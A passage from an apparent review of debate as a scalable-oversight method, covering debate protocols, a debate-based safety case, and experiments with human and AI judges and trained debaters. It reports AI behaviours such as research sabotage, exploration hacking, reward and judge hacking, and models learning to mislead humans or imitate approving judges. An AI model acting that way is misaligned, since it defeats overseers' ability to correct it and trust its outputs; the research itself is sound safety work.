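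If the argument has 100 steps, Bob checks them all and the judge checks one, so she catches the error every time instead of 1% of the time. For a procedure with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

In another version, Alice doesn't write everything down. Instead, the debaters keep halving the disputed part of the computation, as they did with the primes. The dispute over RSA-2048 had a similar form, but in this version Bob can run the procedure himself, so he knows which half contains the error.

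People often disagree about matters of judgement, and the protocol allows for this. One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice must leave out any study with a clear flaw, so she states the probability that a human would see a clear flaw in a particular study, say 75%. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

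Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements then grows with K², regardless of the procedure's length. With K = 1, the protocol as printed still calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement on a disputed step. The theorem describes how this number grows and doesn't provide a practical way to run a debate.

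The protocol also makes strong assumptions about the steps that rely on human judgement. There must be a complete argument in which a person could judge every step, even though nobody will read most of the steps. The debaters must be able to predict those judgements accurately. The protocol treats human judgement as correct, so if people are consistently wrong about some kind of step, it will reward debaters for being wrong in the same way. The 2023 paper leaves open whether a protocol could work with less accurate predictions or with human judges who make such consistent mistakes.

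The complete argument may also be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when the system has to spell it out in steps a human can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection Bob might raise.

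### Putting probabilities on the parts

The 2025 paper proposes a protocol in which the debaters again explore only a small part of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked until they reach one that a human can judge.

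In the last round, Alice gains the difference between Bob's probability and the human verdict if she correctly said whether his probability was too high or too low, and loses it otherwise. Suppose she has split a claim into 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. But if every step is true and she knows it, she gains 0.01 whichever step she picks. Her expected payoff is therefore higher for the sound argument than for the unsound one, although a single check would usually give the same result for both.

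Bob might cheat by calling a claim unlikely and then, once Alice has split it up, giving probabilities that imply it is likely. To discourage this, each round compares his earlier probability for the claim with the one his new probabilities imply. Alice earns a reward for any mismatch if she predicts its direction. Rewards grow from round to round, so if Bob lies early on, an honest Alice can more than make up for it when she catches him.

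This works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are true. Bob says that her conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step must be false, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, and each is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains very little by correcting him.

Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. As in the earlier dispute about published research, overturning the majority would take errors in about a quarter of the favorable studies. If Bob gives each favorable study only a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter of them are wrong is at most 4%. To say that Alice's conclusion is certainly false, he would have to give at least one of them a 25% chance of being wrong, which Alice could challenge.

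Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For the drug studies ρ is 4, and for the chain of 100 steps it is 100.

The designers choose ρ in advance, and it determines the rewards. If they choose 4 and there is only one split, an honest Alice earns 1/16, or about 0.06, against an honest Bob. If Bob flatly denies her conclusion about the drug but keeps his probabilities consistent, she earns at least 0.25, so he does worse by lying. If he does the same with the chain of 100 steps, she earns only 0.01, so he does better by lying.

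Without stability, an honest Alice may lose even though her argument is correct and she can answer every question about it. The paper proves that Bob can still limit a dishonest Alice's average winnings, whether or not her argument is stable. The paper therefore describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety.

The result depends on Bob finding good probabilities. The paper proves that there is a strategy for doing so that doesn't take much more computing power than Alice has. But the proof constructs this strategy using the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. Ordinary training would have to find something about as good. The computing cost also grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split, which would make a single split into 100 steps hopeless. (The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability.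 Three researchers found and fixed it, and they appear as authors on the version dated July 2026.)

Li and colleagues improved on an earlier design, prover-estimator debate, by making honesty a dominant strategy. Their version still needs stability. They also proved that other protocols can't do fundamentally better as long as they treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that they use people's judgements but no other information about how people make them. If the best way of breaking down a claim has d levels, each with stability ρ, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. For example, if each of three levels split a claim into 99 papers, there would be almost a million claims at the bottom, but with ρ = 4, finding a flaw would take on the order of 64 queries. In a chain where every step matters, ρ equals the number of steps, so finding a flaw takes about as many queries as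 checking everything.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that this problem may matter less than it seems if the arguments that depend on every step are mostly mathematical. Debaters could then write those parts as proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for conclusions based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't claim that every important question can be divided in this way.

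### What else would a developer have to show?

A protocol that rewards honest debaters is only part of an argument that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rest. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, doing what would take people a week or two. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data center.

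Their safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. This fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The third claim depends on continued training. An agent may behave differently after deployment because it meets new kinds of questions, or because it only pretended to be honest during training. In the sketch, debates therefore continue while the agent works and cover every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. Before the company uses the finished paper, a separate version of the model debates the paper several times, and it must pass every time.

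The agent could still make some mistakes before the next round of training. If it took 10,000 actions and got 0.1% of them wrong, it would make about ten mistakes. As a worst case, Buhl and colleagues assume the agent would choose its errors to do as much damage as possible, so a developer would have to show that sabotage takes more wrong actions than the agent is likely to get away with. The argument doesn't work in settings where a single mistake could be disastrous.

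A major gap in the first claim is what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. An agent might avoid trying a strategy during training so that training can't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument it wanted to hide from people. Developers would need evidence that the agent wasn't passing up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get it. Ordinary training methods also might not find the best strategies in a reasonable time.

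The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. It also requires that most of the questions the agent will face have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence that they do. Human judges must also be free of large systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest things to establish. Random errors matter less because they should average out over many debates.

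Debate faces two further difficulties. A good researcher's sense of which project is promising may be correct without any step-by-step justification. And a dishonest prover could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate might not catch this, because the human sees only the last subclaim.

Buhl and colleagues themselves say their argument is "not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases more generally. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a system's life, but according to the paper, AI researchers have mostly presented safety cases as justifications for deploying a system that already exists.

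### Have these protocols been tested?

No published experiment seems to have trained language models with either doubly-efficient or prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues reviewed earlier work in October 2026 and cited experiments on debate in general, but none on the prover-estimator protocol.

The closest work is probably *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which one model solves a problem and another criticizes the solution. The critic must either point to a single error that changes the final answer or confirm that there isn't one. This resembles the simple version of doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob points to one step. But the critic is instructed to put the truth ahead of winning, and doesn't estimate probabilities for subclaims.

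*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested a dishonest model with no opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and instructions to argue for wrong ones. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time when Sonnet simply argued for it and 9.1% when Sonnet was told to be more strategic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates are low, but Sonnet knew the right answer and wasn't told to build an argument whose flaw it couldn't find itself.

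A direct test would need debates long enough to hide a mistake from both sides. According to Buhl and colleagues, most debate experiments up to 2025 used a single set of reading-comprehension questions and broke arguments down through only a few levels. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether trained debaters would discover obfuscated arguments on their own, or how often real questions have stable ones.

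## Do judges reach more correct answers after hearing a debate?

In most experiments since 2023, people have judged more accurately after hearing a debate than after hearing a single adviser. AI judges have had mixed results, and some became less accurate. None of these experiments trained the debaters on the verdicts, so they test only the judging half of the proposal.

### How an experiment is scored

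Experimenters use questions whose answers they know but don't tell the judges. If there are two possible answers, a judge who guesses will be right about half the time. A judge who gets 80% right after a debate may have learned nothing from it, because she may already have known most of the answers. Experimenters therefore also measure how well judges do without a debate. Some give the questions to judges who see no debate, and others ask the same judges before and after one. The second method also shows how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled.

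How debate compares with consultancy depends heavily on how much judges trust the consultant. A standard consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it gets 50% right. In open consultancy, the AI system argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. If it is right about 75% of the questions, a judge who always believes it also gets 75% right. Judges could easily get more answers right with debate than with standard consultancy, but fewer than with open consultancy.

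### Evidence that the judge cannot see

Researchers also need debaters who know more than the judge. Most often, they let the debaters read a text that the judge can't, a setup called information asymmetry. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In some of them, debaters can support their claims with verified quotations from the passage, which give the judge a few pieces of evidence that nobody can fake, much like the pixels in the 2018 digit experiment.

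In two papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer these questions. The following year, Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people who had read a passage hidden from the judge, and found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between language models helped both human and AI judges. The human judges were up to 88% accurate, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant arguing alone was more persuasive, because they agreed with the consultant more often.

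Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested AI judges on a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. On tasks with no hidden text, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

Debate also helped less with reading comprehension when the judge could see the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier improvement may have come from debaters finding relevant evidence rather than helping the judge check an argument. Finding evidence is useful, but an AI system far more capable than people would have other advantages too. For example, it might notice a bug that a judge would miss even with the whole program in front of her.

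### When people already have an opinion

Judges have no strong views about what happens in a story they have never read, but they would on many important questions, and they might just pick the debater who agrees with them. To test this, Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources the experimenters had supplied. The debates lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

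Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate. They also started at about the same level, 64.2% and 62.0% respectively, so a person's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted how well they could assess a particular claim.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups responded differently to consultancy, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%, so the larger gap among mainstream judges doesn't necessarily show that debate works better for them.

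Judges often followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, 74.7% of judges switched to the right answer (83 sessions). When the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, only 49.3% of judges kept their answer (140 sessions). Judges were much less likely to abandon a correct answer when an opponent was present. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

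Debate showed no advantage over consultancy in correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Among judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, a third switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 41.9% after a consultancy. The difference was not statistically significant.

Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Rahman and colleagues rated the judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

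People probably had weaker opinions in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, whose debates were about little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They then asked a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the second answer, which is wrong. The researchers made sure that roughly half the people in each condition had the wrong general belief.

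Of the 507 people in the experiments, 92 read a debate on their specific question and then answered it again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The percentages imply that 19 people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, with 16 changing from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

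The rise in the debate group was statistically significant, but its size is hard to interpret because that group happened to start well below 50%, which left more mistakes to correct than in the consultancy group. With so few people, the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that far more people changed their answers in the right direction than in the wrong one after debate, but not after consultancy.

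Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still worse than guessing. Accuracy among people with the right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic, and 58.4% of them got it right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, since the figure is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. However, the 58.4% isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing, so the evidence is weak.

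Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, although their answers were no better. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and the most confident judges were also more likely to be right. In a larger group of people who had read debates, 61.3% gave the right answer, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. A developer could perhaps use only the confident verdicts for training, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

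### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argued in *Confirmation bias* that a scalable oversight method should be able to do better than simply believing a model that is usually right. In their two experiments, participants knew that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person had four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. Everyone could talk to the model before giving a final answer. Half first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, much like a single-round debate.

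People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. People who read both arguments finished at 73% and those who did not finished at 69%, but the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges, which did better with debate than with open consultancy when the model they were overseeing was wrong.

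The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. A separate group of ten people, who had web search but no AI help, also got 73%.

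Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among those who stood to earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

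Trusting the model was a sensible way to score well in these experiments, since hardly any other approach did better. But it is useless for oversight, which aims to find the 25% of answers that are wrong. Overall accuracy can hide improvement at finding them. If a new method helped people catch more of the model's mistakes but also made them reject some of its correct answers, their accuracy might not change.

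The same problem may affect earlier research on scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a language model did better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This is consistent with people using a simple strategy of answering when they know the answer and believing the model when they don't. The strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

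Judges in a real debate might also guess which side the model under test would favor. For example, if the question is whether a model shares its developers' goals, the judge can safely assume that it would say yes. She may then lean toward that answer before the debate begins, because the model is so often right about other things.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The main human experiments with debate couldn't show this, because Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both used consultants that had to argue for an assigned answer. Letting the consultant choose its answer could make a large difference. When Carro and colleagues asked GPT-4o their questions without any debate, it chose the right statement 86% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who had read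 a debate. A person who just asked GPT-4o would have done much better, provided it was trying to tell her the truth, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that.

### When does a critic help an AI judge?

Elasky and colleagues also used open consultancy as their baseline, but with AI judges. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A critic then examined the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker model read everything and decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike most debates, this setup didn't require the two sides to oppose each other or defend anything they thought was false. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so there was no information asymmetry.

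The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct solutions and wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions were correct, a judge who approved every one would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

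They tested five pairs of models. With three of them, adding the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points. The figures for each pair were as follows:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
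| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. It was better in the three successful pairs but not in the other two, where the judge had little to gain by listening to it. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough for a model, since this was true in all five pairs.

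When judges in the successful pairs reached the right verdict, they had nearly always worked through the problem themselves, whereas judges in the unsuccessful pairs checked much less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. It tended to summarize the two sides' arguments instead of finding out who was right.

It isn't clear which of these two differences matters more, because the unsuccessful pairs had both problems. Telling their effects apart would require a pair with a good critic and a careless judge, or the reverse. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs.

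Where the critic helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. Their approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This would be valuable in training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, in which each side could respond to the other, judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who only wants a verdict could therefore save money by asking for a single critique.

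This result differs from the holiday debate, where the verdict changed with every reply, perhaps because the critics here mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented faults. If they had been trying to mislead the judge, the proposer's reply would probably have mattered more. The judges could also test many objections themselves, for instance by working out what a program would do with a particular input, while a claim that a passport won't arrive in time is harder to test.

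### AI judges who may already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. When these judges relied on what they already knew, most of them answered well before any debate and gained little or nothing from it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, which could be due to chance, and fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, which is no better than guessing.

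To make the AI judges more like the human ones, the researchers told some of them to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to become more committed to whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose slightly when the belief was true, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its overall accuracy rose from about 50% to 60%.

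These results are hard to interpret because each judge was instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons. A judge that ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction, whereas a person who believes that supersonic aircraft don't exist has no such instruction to follow.

Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results from a similar technique. They gave GPT-4o judges the ages, political views and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could see the judge's profile and 77.3% when they couldn't. GPT-4o judges without a profile scored 69.8%, about the same as people. Reassuringly, the judges were no less accurate when debaters could tailor their arguments to them, although nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the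 profiles.

### Do several judges do better than one?

If different judges make different mistakes, a panel might be harder to mislead than any one judge. Carro and colleagues tested this both by having some judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer and by counting the votes of judges who had not spoken to each other.

Of the methods tried with people, voting gave the highest accuracy after a debate. The researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three, making 72 groups in all. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

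Most of this gain probably came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals in the larger group who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time, so voting seems to have added between one and four points. The researchers also formed the panels afterwards from people who had taken part in other experiments, so the members never judged together as a panel.

Talking to each other did not make people more accurate. Groups talked for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

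Discussion could lower accuracy when every judge was a copy of the same model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge outnumbered two to one after the debate changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the lone judge adopted the majority's answer 53.8% of the time, and the panels' overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

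In these panels, when agreement was optional, lone judges that were right abandoned their answer 25.8% of the time, while lone judges that were wrong adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Ideally, the judges that were right would be harder to move. In panels of seven, judges in a minority were also more likely to abandon a right answer than to adopt one.

Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they also point out that the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more firmly. The difference was not statistically significant after they accounted for the judges' confidence.

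Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were now more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or of backgrounds made the difference. They did not test voting in mixed panels. Adding judges, from three to seven, did not significantly improve final accuracy in any kind of panel, perhaps because judges with the same weakness tend to make the same mistake.

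### Why do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the judges lacked. If a judge lacks a fact that she could recognize as important, a debater can supply it. Judges who couldn't see a story lacked such facts, as probably did many people in the experiments on COVID-19 and little-known technology. Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions in the technology experiment, so the debaters had few facts to add, and half of what it was given argued for something false. When the judge has all the facts, as in the programming tasks, a debate has to help her reason about them, which depends on how good the criticism is and whether she is willing to check it.

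The gap in ability between debaters and judge may matter too. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could make a judge less accurate if it was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models too weak to evaluate their arguments. This explanation does not easily fit the results for people, who benefited most clearly even though Carro and colleagues assume the gap was largest for them. They acknowledge that people and language models differ in other ways. For instance, developers train models to answer questions directly, which may prepare them poorly for weighing two opposing arguments.

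The choice of baseline also explains some of the results, since debate compares well with a consultant that has to mislead the judge half the time. Elasky and colleagues removed this advantage and still found a benefit in three of their five pairs, so the weakness of ordinary consultancy can't explain every positive result. The most informative experiment with human judges would compare a full debate with a strong model's unprompted answer, on questions hard enough that the model is often wrong. It would have to report judges' accuracy separately for the questions the model got wrong, since that is when judges need help.

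## What do debaters learn when they are trained to win?

Training gives a debater thousands of attempts, so it can learn what the judge falls for, which it couldn't do from a single debate. Each time the debater wins, the training algorithm makes the arguments it used more likely, whether they were sound or only exploited a weakness in the judge. A judge who does well on a few hundred debates between untrained debaters may therefore do much worse once the debaters have adapted to her mistakes.

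Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. The finished system may give only its opening answer, so the main question is whether training makes those answers more accurate. The judge's accuracy matters mostly as a means to that end.

### Training on approval alone

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no opponent, could teach a model to convince people of wrong answers. They trained small language models on QuALITY reading questions and on programming problems, then gave people three minutes to check each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to check each program.

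After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although hardly any more were correct. In one version of the reading experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, contradicted themselves less, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the checkers' simple tests.

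These figures may well overstate the problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious flaws in the training. The reward model for the reading questions never received the passage, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases.

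Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, which also meant switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the shortened passages, the newer model learned very little, but it didn't hack the reward either. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and did so without the human checkers. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But a model that can't earn its reward by giving correct answers has little to learn except how to make its answers convincing.

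### Self-play before a judge

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters, which did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report that training debaters could improve judges' accuracy, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions before a version of GPT-4 Turbo that couldn't see the passage. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side, and didn't use the correct answers.

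The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before self-play. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the passage than before, while the consultant tended to quote less and repeated itself. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a second judge that had played no part in the training. The two judges agreed closely about which versions of the debater were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about the consultants (0.51). The consultants seem to have learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

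There is less evidence that the debaters learned to refute each other. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. When it read speeches by two consultants side by side, one for each answer and neither written in reply to the other, it was right 75% of the time. Debates with one turn, which gave no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two. Most of the benefit apparently came from seeing the evidence for both answers, not from the refutation that Irving and colleagues had counted on.

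### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published a much larger test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

The task was competition mathematics. A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it read her solution and wrote a short critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read everything and ruled eight independent times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share, so six verdicts out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25.

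The judge stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the debaters could at first, but they soon overtook it. During debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, using the verdicts of a judge that saw only her solution, and ran a separate experiment in which they rewarded her directly for correct answers.

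They measured hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge approved, TN the wrong answers it rejected, FP the wrong answers it approved, and FN the correct answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

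Suppose 75 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge approves 70 of them along with 5 wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between approval and correctness is 0.73. If Alice becomes more convincing but no better at mathematics, the judge might approve 74 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Her average reward, which is the share of her answers approved, would rise from 0.75 to 0.94, while the MCC would fall to 0.34.

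Something like this happened when Alice trained alone. Her reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy rose for a while, then declined. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. On problems held back from training, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone on the judge's verdicts and training her on the true answers.

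The two-point gain is small. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important result is probably that debate stayed near its peak. The researchers found each peak by checking Alice's answers, which a developer couldn't do on tasks where nobody knows the answers. The developer wouldn't know when to stop and might train for too long, which would make the model worse without Bob.

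When Alice trained alone, she learned to write with great authority, to declare problems faulty, and to add text that imitated an approving judge or opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such imitations. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't pick up most of these habits when she trained with Bob, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty.

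Hacking also began sooner when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A trick Alice discovers on a few problems may therefore work on nearly all of them.

### The critic's habits, and the word limit

Although Bob's usual instructions put the truth ahead of winning, his reward depended on the judge ruling against Alice. Early in training he often conceded that she was right, but by the end he rarely did. When the researchers instead told him to make the strongest case he could against Alice, he ended up behaving the same way. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

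Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, her accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and have not tried it on a model that had already learned to mislead through training.

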